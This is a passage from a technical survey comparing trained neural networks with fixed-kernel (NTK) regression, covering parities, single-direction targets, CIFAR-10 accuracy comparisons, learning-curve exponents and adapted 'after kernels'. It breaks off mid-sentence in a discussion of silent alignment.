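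### What counts as feature learning

Researchers still dispute the definition of feature learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues report that researchers agree only that it requires the network's hidden activations on a given input to change during training. An infinitely wide network in the lazy regime therefore learns no features.

Training can change a network's features without changing the predictions of kernel regression on them. For example, if training doubled every activation in the last hidden layer, the last-layer kernel would become four times as large. Its eigenmodes and the ratios between its eigenvalues would stay the same, so ridgeless regression would make the same predictions.

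A stronger definition requires the features to align with the directions in input space that matter for the target. The kernel computed from the new features then has larger eigenvalues for functions of those directions, so fitting those functions takes less data. A network can meet this definition without meeting the weaker one because, as shown below, the weights of a wide network can collectively align with the target while each activation barely moves.

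### The argument against fixed kernels

The case against kernel regression as a model of practical networks has four premises.

1. A fixed kernel divides n units of learnability among its eigenmodes by eigenvalue, whatever the labels are.
2. Some targets lie in modes that a kernel with certain symmetries must rank low.
3. Networks trained by gradient descent learn some of these targets from far fewer examples.
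4. Practical tasks resemble such targets.

If all four premises are true, kernel theory overestimates how much data practical networks need. The first premise follows from the conservation law and is the most secure. A related bound covers every kernel method, whatever loss it minimises, because any such method returns a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which span at most n dimensions. For M orthogonal target functions, each with mean square 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most n, so the average squared error over the M targets is at least 1 − n/M.

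Parities are the standard example. A parity takes a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and returns the product of a fixed subset of them. There are 2ᵈ parities, and they are mutually orthogonal when every input is equally likely. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) concludes that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2ᵈ examples to guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every parity, even if the method chooses its training inputs in advance.

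With d = 21 and ε = 0.25, that is about 1.57 million examples. Someone free to choose the inputs could identify the parity from 22 labels: the label of one input and those of the 21 inputs that differ from it in a single coordinate. The label changes sign exactly when the altered coordinate belongs to the subset.

However, for any single parity φ, the kernel K(x, x') = φ(x)φ(x') has φ as its only eigenmode and learns it from one example. Premise 1 therefore shows only that no kernel can learn every parity efficiently. To show that a particular target is hard, one also has to restrict the kernel.

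### Why symmetric kernels rank parities low

Rotating both inputs does not change the NTK of a fully connected network. For strings of +1s and −1s, the kernel therefore depends only on the number of coordinates in which two strings agree. Reordering the coordinates does not change this number, so all parities of k coordinates have the same eigenvalue. With d = 30, there are 27,405 parities of four coordinates, and each has a learnability of at most n/27,405.

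The parity of all d coordinates needs a different argument, because there is only one such parity. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon and colleagues use a theorem by Yang and Salman about kernels of fully connected networks. It states that the eigenvalue never increases with size among parities of odd size, or among parities of even size. This follows from the powers of the inner product x · x' that make up such a kernel. With three coordinates, for example, the cube gives a weight of 7 to each single coordinate and 6 to the product of all three.

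Suppose d is odd. Then 2^(d−1) parities have odd size, and the full parity has the smallest eigenvalue among them. If it also has the smallest learnability, this learnability is at most n/2^(d−1), because the total is at most n. The error is at least (1 − L)², where L is the learnability, so reaching an error of ε takes at least

2^(d−1)(1 − √ε)

examples. For d = 21 and ε = 0.25 this is 524,288, a quarter of all possible inputs. The step from smaller eigenvalues to smaller learnabilities relies on the approximate test-error formula, so the bound is not fully rigorous. Bengio and colleagues had already shown in 2006 that parity is exponentially hard for Gaussian kernels. The newer argument covers the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth.

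Rotational symmetry also limits kernels on other kinds of data. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) proves a lower bound on the bias of rotation-invariant kernels as the dimension grows. The bound holds with a ridge penalty, and also without one if the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay above a positive constant.

Full parity is a poor test of premise 3 because it is hard for gradient-trained networks too. Any function of fewer than d coordinates is uncorrelated with full parity, so a network that has picked out only some of the coordinates gains nothing from them, and gradient descent has almost no signal to follow. A sparse parity, the product of a few coordinates out of many, is a fairer test.

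### Sparse parities

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) uses sparse parities to compare a trained two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons and kernel ridge regression with the NTK of a four-layer network. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

| Coordinates | Size of the parity | Parities of that size | Training examples | NTK test error | Network test error |
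|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.0050 |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The kernel results fit the counting argument. The kernel's error is well below 1 only in the second row, which is also the only row with more training examples than parities of the same size. For a parity of four out of 30 coordinates, no rotation-invariant kernel could get an error below 0.63 from 10,000 examples, and reaching 0.25 would take at least 20,600.

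The network's error is about three million times smaller than the kernel's in the fourth row but only 16 times smaller in the last. Ganguli and Constantinescu kept the best of three random starts for each network, which favours the network slightly but could hardly explain the larger gaps. The experiment is good evidence for premise 3, at least for parities of three or four coordinates.

One claim is that a two-layer network can learn a parity of k coordinates from a number of samples polynomial in d times 2^O(k). The theory cited in support is narrower, since the title of Glasgow's paper describes a case study of XOR, the parity of two coordinates.

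Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a different task, using a data distribution in d dimensions. They proved that the network minimising the regularised loss learns it from on the order of d examples, while the NTK needs at least on the order of d². Gradient descent may not find that network.

### Targets that depend on one direction

The difficulty with parities also arises with continuous inputs. Let the inputs vary equally in all d directions, and let the target be f(x) = g(u · x), where u is an unknown direction and g is a function of one variable. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so regression still needs about dᵐ examples to learn the degree-m part of g.

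A network can instead first estimate the d entries of u, which leaves only a one-dimensional function to learn. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that when the target is a single neuron, a network with one hidden neuron learns it from about d ln d examples, or about 6,900 when d = 1,000. A kernel needs hundreds of thousands for the quadratic part alone. The paper also cites proofs that, as d grows, the kernel's error stays above a positive constant if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of d.

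That constant may be small. For a ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, the linear part of the target accounts for 73% of its variance, the quadratic part for 23% and all higher degrees together for 3%. A kernel can therefore explain 73% of the variance once n is well above d, and almost 97% once n is well above d². A kernel learns almost nothing about targets without a linear part until n approaches d² or more, so the gap is much larger for them.

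### How one gradient step finds the direction

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out how much of this a network can do in its first step of training. Their network has one hidden layer of N neurons with activation function σ, and the standard factor 1/√N multiplies its output. The output weights aᵢ are themselves of order 1/√N, so the output starts near zero. The first step changes only the hidden weights wᵢ. Because the output is near zero, the initial error on example j is simply the label yⱼ, and gradient descent moves wᵢ in proportion to

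aᵢ × (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼσ'(wᵢ · xⱼ)xⱼ.

Ba and colleagues proved that one can replace σ' by its average with little error when n, N and d are large. This leaves aᵢ times the vector (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, which is the same for every neuron. All the neurons therefore move along the same line, each by a different amount.

This line points roughly along u. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are g(u · x) without noise, the average of yx is cu, where c measures the linear part of g. With n examples, the vector also has a random part, whose squared length is about d/n times the mean square of the labels. The squared cosine of the angle between the vector and u is therefore about

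c²/(c² + E[y²]d/n).

For a ReLU target with its mean subtracted, four examples per input dimension give a squared cosine of 0.75 between the estimated and true directions. A random direction would average 1/d, where d is the input dimension.

To measure how useful the new features are, Ba and colleagues kept them fixed and fitted the last layer by ridge regression on a second set of examples. They let n, d and N grow in proportion. In that limit, regression with the network's initial NTK, its initial last-layer kernel or any of a wide range of rotation-invariant kernels can do no better than the best linear function of the inputs.

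The result depends on the step size. If the step size stays constant as the network widens, each neuron's weights and activations hardly change. The weight matrix as a whole can still gain a direction that aligns with u if the step size is above a threshold, and the test error falls below that of the initial features. But the error never falls below that of the best linear function, and the improvement vanishes when the network is much wider than the input dimension.

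A step size of order √N changes the weights by about their starting size. The input to neuron i becomes roughly bᵢz + ξᵢ, where z = u · x, bᵢ is how far the neuron's weights moved along u, and ξᵢ comes from its random starting weights. Averaging over many neurons with similar bᵢ removes the random part and leaves a nonlinear function of z, which the last layer can use.

Suppose the activation function and the target are both the error function erf, an S-shaped curve. Neurons with bᵢ = √3 average to exactly erf(z). Ba and colleagues proved that the test error is then at most of order d/n, so it approaches zero as the number of examples per dimension grows. The kernels' test error cannot fall below the nonlinear part of erf, which is about 9% of its mean square. One step is therefore enough to give a lower error than the kernels, though the improvement on this target is modest.

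The mechanism works only if the target has a linear part. If g(z) = z² − 1, the average of yx is zero and the shared vector contains only noise. The same is true of a parity of two or more coordinates, so the networks in the table must have learned from the smaller terms that the approximation drops. Ba and colleagues note that on some targets gradient descent can search for a long time before its weights align at all.

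The proof also requires separate examples for the two stages of training and an activation function that suits the target. As well as the erf case, Ba and colleagues prove an advantage over the kernels when the activation function and the target's nonlinearity are both tanh, another S-shaped curve. They expect that learning a good representation generally takes more than one step, even for a target that depends on one direction.

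### Depth and the sawtooth

The targets so far are hard for kernels because the inputs have many dimensions. Ganguli and Constantinescu also studied a target that becomes harder with depth while the inputs stay on a circle. It is built from the tent function, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Applying this function L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, which a network with L layers of two neurons can represent exactly.

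In NTK regression, the sawtooth is a high-frequency function. Ganguli and Constantinescu used a version of the NTK with bias terms, so that the 1/k² decay of its eigenvalues holds for every number of cycles k. Adding layers raises the eigenvalues but doesn't change this rate. The squared kernel norm of the sawtooth therefore grows as 4ᴸ, and they concluded that NTK regression needs a number of examples proportional to 4ᴸ. They also proved that the best possible method for learning networks of this size needs at most L⁴ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At L = 12, 4ᴸ is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

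The proof of the 4ᴸ bound has a gap. It takes a lower bound on the error for the hardest function with a given norm and applies it to the sawtooth, which need not be the hardest. The counting argument for parities suggests a smaller bound, proportional to 2ᴸ. A wave with k cycles ranks below about 2k slower sines and cosines, so its learnability is at most about n/(2k), and for the sawtooth k is proportional to 2ᴸ. The equation for κ gives the same scaling. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/k² and no ridge, the learnability of a wave with k cycles reaches 1/2 when n is about πk.

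The number of examples is therefore of order 2ᴸ, or roughly ten thousand at L = 12. It still grows exponentially with depth, so the main conclusion holds. But the advantage appears at a much greater depth than the published comparison suggests, because 2ᴸ exceeds L⁴ only beyond L = 16, again ignoring constants.

The sawtooth supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because gradient descent fails to learn it. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried deeper and wider networks, residual connections, several optimisers and starting from the known exact weights. From L = 5 upwards, every network ended with an error of about 1/12, the same as predicting the mean everywhere. The sawtooth with L = 5 has only 16 peaks, and according to the κ equation, ridgeless NTK regression should recover about 99% of its main wave from 1,000 noiseless examples. At this depth, the kernel should do much better than the networks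 they trained.

Ganguli and Constantinescu found no large advantage for networks on smooth targets. They fitted cosines of one to five cycles with the NTK and with a two-layer network of 2,048 neurons. With 50 examples, the network had the lower error on the slowest cosine, 0.0000025 against 0.000034. With 5,000 examples, the NTK had lower errors on these targets, about 10⁻¹¹ against 10⁻⁷. They conclude that the gap depends on how well the kernel suits the target, and that networks do not beat kernels in general.

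### When the inputs favour the kernel

Premise 4 is harder to test because nobody can write down the target function of a practical task. One common view is that such functions are compositional, meaning they combine many simple functions, each of only a few variables. *Position* (2025) argues that a theory of deep learning must include this property, but it also cites a cryptographic result that no efficient method can learn every such function from examples alone. A compact description of the target is therefore not enough to make it learnable. Learning it may also require a suitable architecture, intermediate supervision or further structure in the target.

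Another objection, from Ghorbani and colleagues, is that even if the labels depend on only a few directions, a kernel can do well when the inputs also vary mostly along those directions. The labels of photographs, for instance, depend mainly on coarse, low-frequency patterns, which also account for most of the variation between photographs.

In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance in each of these signal directions as in each of the others. A linear function of one signal direction then has an eigenvalue about r² times as large as one of an irrelevant direction. If the signal directions still hold only a small part of the total variance, regression needs about d/r² examples to learn the linear part of the target, compared with d for evenly spread inputs. It cannot need fewer than about d₀, because there are d₀ signal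 directions to learn. This gives an effective dimension of

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Ghorbani and colleagues proved that a rotation-invariant kernel learns the degree-m part of the target once n is somewhat larger than d_effᵐ. The table gives this threshold for d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the sizes they used in simulations.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for the quadratic part | Examples for the cubic part |
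|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

At a ratio of 64, the kernel does about as well as it would with the 1,008 irrelevant directions removed from the data, so a network gains little by learning the signal directions. The network could still have an advantage if the target depended on only one of the 16 signal directions, since a kernel treats them all alike. As with the uneven inputs of *Learning between the peaks*, the kernel's benefit depends on the target lying along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

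Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the smallest error a neural network can achieve with a given number of neurons does not depend on r. This result concerns what a network can represent, not what it learns from a finite sample. In simulations with a polynomial target of degree four and no linear part, NTK regression had a much higher test error than a trained network of 4,096 neurons, and its error rose quickly as the inputs became more even. The network's error also rose, though more slowly, and the theorem does not explain this increase.

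They then altered real images to test for the same mechanism. In one experiment they added high-frequency noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, which spread the variance more evenly over the input directions. On the original images, a two-layer network, its random-features and NTK versions and the corresponding kernels all had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy rapidly, while the network lost it much more slowly.

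A second experiment left the high frequencies unchanged and replaced the low-frequency part of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied mostly in the low frequencies, but these frequencies no longer contained information about the label. NTK regression again deteriorated much faster than the trained networks, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

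These experiments support the claim that fixed kernels do well on ordinary images partly because the most informative directions also have the most variance. They count against premise 4 for such images, since a target that depends on a few directions is hard for a kernel only if the inputs do not vary more along those directions than along others. The evidence is qualitative because the alterations change the difficulty of the task as well as the match between inputs and labels. The experiments also do not establish how large the gap between trained networks and their kernels is on unaltered data, which requires comparing the two directly.

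## Experiments that compare trained networks with fixed kernels

Measuring how much a practical network gains by changing its features requires training the network and running regression with its kernel on the same unaltered data. The kernel could match the network's accuracy at a given sample size, its rate of improvement with more data, or the order in which it learns functions. It could also match only the network's general behaviour, for example by having a power-law learning curve. Fixed kernels have done best in tests of the order of learning and worst in tests of the rate of improvement.

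### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The early comparisons measured accuracy. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient method for computing the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. If it also averages its last layer over all positions (pooling), computing the kernel requires comparing every position in one image with every position in the other. For two CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about a million pairs per layer.

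They used all 50,000 training images and gave the finite networks 1,024 channels per layer. They trained with squared loss and the best of three learning rates, without data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalisation (which rescales activations). The table gives test accuracy.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | NTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | NTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
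| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels did better than the networks in shallow designs but worse in deep ones. Without pooling, depth raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points but hardly changed the kernel's. The three-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training labels, so its result partly reflects incomplete training. With pooling and more than three layers, the networks led by five to seven points. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on the NTK probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

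However, a gap in accuracy need not come from feature learning. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) varied the training conditions to see which ones mattered. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. Their baseline training used squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. They tuned each kernel's ridge parameter on separate images.

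| Model | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Network, basic training | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Average of 64 such networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Network with weight decay, larger steps and early stopping | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| NTK, whitened images | 59.7% | 69.8% | 83.2% |
| Network, basic training, whitened images | 44.9% | 61.4% | 83.8% |

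A single fully connected network did much worse than its kernel, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks removed the difference. Most of the deficit therefore came from variation between networks caused by their random starting weights, which kernel regression does not have. Convolutional networks with pooling already outperformed their kernels, and averaging widened their lead from about four points to eight, so random variation cannot explain that lead.

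Whitening rescales the images so that their variance spreads more evenly over the input directions. Moderate whitening raised the pooled kernel's accuracy by six points, to within about half a point of a single network trained on whitened images. Since whitening ignores the labels, much of the original gap seems to come from a mismatch between the kernel and the covariance of the images, which preprocessing can correct without feature learning.

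Networks trained with weight decay or larger steps also depart from kernel regression. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge penalty corresponds to pulling them towards their starting values. In the network without pooling, weight decay alone had little effect, but combining it with early stopping raised accuracy from 61% to 76%. The choice of loss matters less, but cross-entropy gave the networks a small, consistent advantage over squared loss. Comparisons that use squared loss therefore slightly understate the networks' performance. Numerical precision can affect the kernels, because in 32-bit arithmetic rounding errors begin to exceed the smallest eigenvalues of pooled kernels at around 10,000 examples.

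Comparing networks with kernels was harder under data augmentation, because augmentation multiplies the number of examples and the computation needed to solve kernel regression exactly grows as the cube of that number. Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread the computation over many machines and used an iterative solver in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023). This let them expand the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images, with random flips, crops and changes of colour or contrast.

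With this augmentation, the fully connected kernel reached 64.1% and the convolutional kernel without pooling reached 81.3%. Augmented networks from the 2020 study reached 65.3% and 83.9% with small steps and no weight decay, and 69.4% and 85.6% with larger steps and weight decay. The networks were one to three points ahead when training stayed close to the conditions of the kernel theory and four or five points ahead otherwise. The two studies used different augmentations, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

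The best kernel was based on Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling. It reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for a Myrtle network trained with augmentation. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The kernel made about twice as many errors as the network on both test sets.

On other data the kernels did relatively better. Adlam and colleagues used 100,000 small ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, without augmentation, and their kernel classified 44.7% of the test images correctly, against 43.1% and 45.4% for two trained networks. A kernel for graphs, fitted to 350,000 molecules, predicted biological activity with an average precision of 0.265. Comparable trained networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method known at the time scored 0.301. On the synthetic images of CIFAR-5m, a Myrtle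 kernel fitted to 1.6 million examples reached 89.5% accuracy and a residual network reached 89.4%. But the comparison gives no sample size for the network, so it cannot establish that the two learn equally efficiently.

### How fast the error falls with more data

All these results depend on the sample size used for the comparison, because two learning curves can cross. Choices such as whitening or averaging can also change a gap of several points. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore compares the slopes of the curves.

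If the errors of a network and a kernel both fall as n⁻ᵝ, with the same β but different constants, the kernel needs a fixed multiple of the network's data to reach the same error, and better tuning might remove the difference. If the exponents differ, the multiple grows with n, and eventually no improvement in the constant can make up for it. A difference in exponent also tests the theory more directly. For power-law eigenvalues without noise, the exponent in the test-error formula depends only on the kernel and the target, so this kernel cannot reproduce the learning curve of a network with a different exponent.

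Vyas and colleagues compared two kernels with a convolutional network that had 64 channels in its first layer. One kernel was the NTK computed from the network's starting weights, and the other was the NTK of the same architecture at infinite width. They used two tasks with plenty of data: telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and telling odd from even digits in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They trained all three models with squared loss and the same gradient method, learning rate and momentum, and stopped each at its best point. They also scaled the weights so that all three models would coincide at infinite width.

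They fitted the classification error with the curve A(1/n + a)ᵝ, where the constant a lets the error level off. The exponents β were as follows.

| Model | Dogs or horses | Odd or even digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| NTK of the network's starting weights | 0.185 | 0.19 |

On the first task, the network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000. If one ignores the levelling off, the network needs about 10 times as much data to halve its error, the infinite-width kernel about 26 times as much and the kernel of the starting weights about 42 times as much. When the network gets 100 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel needs about 760 times as much to reduce its error by the same factor.

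Vyas and colleagues also solved the kernel regressions directly with the best ridge parameter. This gave worse test results than gradient descent, so training the kernels with gradient descent did not put them at a disadvantage. Subtracting the network's random initial output also had little effect, changing the error with 64,000 examples from 4.12% to 4.15%.

They then changed the network's training on the dogs-and-horses task.

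| Change | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels in the first layer | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels in the first layer | 0.279 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| All training examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No early stopping, with 512 channels | 0.292 |
| Learning rate three times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |

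The exponent of the infinite-width kernel was 0.213, or 0.219 without early stopping. The network improved faster in every case except training with very small steps, where its exponent fell slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel but stayed above that of the kernel of its starting weights.

This exception matters because the kernel theory assumes small steps, while much of the network's advantage in slope at this width seems to depend on larger ones. All the learning rates were still below the limit at which training of the corresponding kernel models diverges, so the theory would not have predicted failure. It was impractical for Vyas and colleagues to test whether the network's advantage disappears entirely as the steps shrink. They did test this on synthetic data with noisy inputs, where the label was the product of two of the 30 coordinates. As the steps became smaller, the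 network's error settled below that of both kernels, so large steps are not always necessary for a network to beat its kernel, although they lowered the error further here.

The network's exponent ranged from 0.204 to 0.333 as the learning rate changed, so tuning affects slopes too. The evidence is also limited to two image tasks with two classes each, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings.

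Their experiments with width support the same conclusion. With 4,000 examples of dogs and horses, the error of the kernel of the starting weights fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel as the network widened. The trained network's error fell at first but then rose towards the same limit. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where they used 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels.

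*More Is Better* proves that more random features never hurt with the best ridge, and the kernel of the starting weights behaved as this would suggest. The trained network did not, because widening it under the standard scaling also stops its features from changing. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined with width less often. It rose in most of their experiments, but convolutional networks without pooling did best at an intermediate width under the scaling used in NTK theory.

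Kernel theory describes the beginning of training. With 64,000 examples, the network and the model that used its starting kernel had very similar test errors for the first 140 steps, a little under half a pass through the data, after which their errors diverged. Vyas and colleagues also added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, with its coefficients fixed at the starting weights, but this did not reproduce the network's slope.

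A fixed kernel's learning curve is similar in general shape to a network's. Adlam and colleagues found that the errors of three kernels on CIFAR-5m followed power laws over four to five orders of magnitude in sample size, so a power law alone is not a sign of feature learning. The exponents were larger for the kernels of more complex architectures, and largest for the one with pooling. Some other fixed kernel might therefore match the slope of the dogs-and-horses network. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, having tested only the kernels that correspond to that network in the theory. In the label-noise experiments discussed earlier, networks and kernels also behaved similarly in general, but there were large differences in the predicted amount of harm.

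### Which functions a network learns first

Kernel theory is better at predicting the order in which networks learn different functions than how much of each function they learn. On small problems it predicts both well, as it did for the learnabilities that Simon and colleagues measured in finite networks. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduces a software library for infinite-width calculations, compares the infinite-width prediction on a small example with the average of 100 trained networks that had 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, and finds close agreement. These results confirm that wide networks behave much like their kernels on simple tasks, but the theory gives good reason to expect agreement in such cases.

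*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* reports a harder test, on networks whose features change. Each network had two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons with the activation max(z, 0) and learned a single target, a Hermite polynomial in the principal coordinates of the data, from new examples at every step. The data were either Gaussian inputs in 200 dimensions or CIFAR-5m images. The experimenters measured the training time, defined as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, until the mean squared error fell to 0.1. They also checked that the first layer's weights had grown in the directions the target used, as expected if the networks learned features.

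The kernel eigenvalue λ of each polynomial, calculated from the covariance of the data, predicted the training time well. Polynomials with larger eigenvalues took less time, so the networks learned them in nearly the same order as a fixed kernel would. However, the training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), rather than λ⁻¹ as in the lazy regime. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another's takes 100 times as long to learn in the lazy regime, but only about 10 times as long when the features change.

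A model with one or two weights shows how the two exponents can arise. Let the target be an eigenmode φ and let the model be w√λ φ, with a single weight w that starts at zero. Write q for the fraction of the target that the model has learned, so q = w√λ. Gradient descent with small steps on half the squared error gives

dq/dt = λ(1 − q),

so reaching a given q takes a time proportional to 1/λ. Now replace w with the product of two weights, ab, which start at the same small positive value. The fraction learned is q = ab√λ, and the equation becomes

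dq/dt = 2√λ q(1 − q).

Here q grows exponentially at a rate proportional to √λ, so the learning time is proportional to 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor. Each weight speeds up the learning of the other, as when a network strengthens a feature and its reliance on that feature at the same time. The networks in the experiment are far more complicated, but this model shows that feature learning can shorten training without changing the order of learning.

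The result held when the experimenters changed the learning rate, the batch size, the network's width and the covariance of the data. Using a shallower network multiplied all the training times by a common factor but left the exponent unchanged. Changing the scale of the network's output did change the exponent. A very large scale brought the network into the lazy regime, where the time was proportional to 1/λ, as expected. With a very small scale, the time depended even more weakly on λ, at about λ^(−0.4), though this exponent probably depends on other training choices.

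The experiment is strong evidence that networks learn the polynomials it covers in the order the fixed kernel predicts, but it contradicts the kernel's prediction of how long each one takes. Each network learned only one polynomial, so the experiment does not test how several parts of one target compete during training. The targets were also products of a few principal coordinates. Networks might depart from the kernel's order if the inputs varied equally in all directions, because they can learn a target that depends on one direction sooner than other targets with the same eigenvalue.

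### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Networks may stay closer to a fixed kernel if they start from pretrained rather than random weights. Fine-tuning can adapt a language model with more than 100 million parameters to a new task using only a few dozen examples, often without harmful overfitting. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether this works because the weights change so little that the model's NTK stays nearly fixed.

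Malladi and colleagues extended the NTK theory to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and tested on 14 language tasks whether fine-tuning behaves like training with a fixed kernel. It often did when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word, which is close to the model's pretraining task. They also used the kernel view to propose an explanation for why fine-tuning can work when it changes the weights only within a small subspace. The more recent evidence on fine-tuning mentioned earlier agrees with this work.

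This evidence mainly concerns how the model changes during fine-tuning. Nearly linear training does not guarantee that kernel regression will match the network's accuracy, and in the earlier CIFAR-100 comparison a fine-tuned network did better than regression with its NTK. The kernel in these experiments also differs from that of a randomly initialised network because its features come from pretraining. It stays fixed during fine-tuning, so its success on a new task cannot explain how the network learned those features.

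## Kernels that adapt to the data

Practical networks learn functions in roughly the order that a fixed kernel predicts, but their error falls faster with more data than it predicts. An intermediate view is that training adapts the NTK to the task, and the final network is close to kernel regression with the adapted NTK. The theory of kernel regression could then still describe trained networks, if the way training produces the adapted kernel can be explained.

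### The NTK during and after training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the NTKs of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network normally at first, then replaced it with its linearisation at the current weights and finished training with the linear model. Switching at the start gives regression with the initial kernel. Switching after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. After 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs, switching no longer reduced accuracy. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then changed slowly and steadily.

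This test somewhat favours the kernel, because the linear model starts from the output of a partly trained network. Late in training, the linear model would match the network even if its kernel were useless. Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, discarded the output and kept only the "after kernel", the NTK calculated from the trained weights. The experiments used networks of about 100,000 weights, trained to tell apart two MNIST digits, or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Long then fitted a kernel classifier that separates the training classes by the widest possible margin. For fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on the animals, the after kernel gave much lower test error than the initial one. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For much of training, the kernel classifier was also more accurate than the network that supplied the kernel,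 though the network eventually caught up. Larger learning rates produced better kernels at the same training loss.

Vyas and colleagues repeated the comparison at many sample sizes on their dogs-and-horses task. When they trained a network on n examples and fitted its after kernel to the same n examples, the test error stayed very close to the network's. A single after kernel, held fixed as the sample size varied, did not reproduce the network's learning curve. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples gave learning curves with exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network and 0.185 for the initial kernel. The kernel itself kept improving with more data, so regression on only 500 examples became steadily more accurate as the number of examples used to train the kernel rose from 500 to about a million.

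They also disputed the idea that the kernel improves quickly at first and then slowly. On logarithmic axes, the test error of the extracted kernel barely changed for the first half epoch, then fell at a constant slope until measurements ended at 32 epochs. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since a steady power law looks like a fast start and a slow finish on linear axes.

### Why the final kernel can be enough

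The agreement between the network and its after kernel is surprising because the outputs move according to the current NTK, Kₜ, at each moment t of training, so the final function depends on every kernel along the way. The last kernel alone determines the final function in one simple case, when the kernel changes only in overall size, Kₜ = g(t)K, and the initial output is zero. The factor g(t) changes the speed of training but not its path, so training still ends at k(x)K⁻¹y.

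Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that networks with small initial weights can come close to this case. They called the mechanism silent alignment, because the kernel turns towards the target before the loss visibly falls. It is easiest to follow in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · Wx, whose NTK is

(Wx) · (Wx') + |a|² x · x'.

Suppose the initial weights have a small scale σ and the target is a linear function of strength s. At first, a and W both grow exponentially along the direction relevant to the target, and the kernel aligns with it after a time of about 1/s. The output is a product of two small quantities, so it stays negligible until a time of about (1/s) ln(s/σ²). With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel aligns at around t = 1 and the loss starts to fall at around t = 9, after which the kernel mostly grows in size without changing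 direction.

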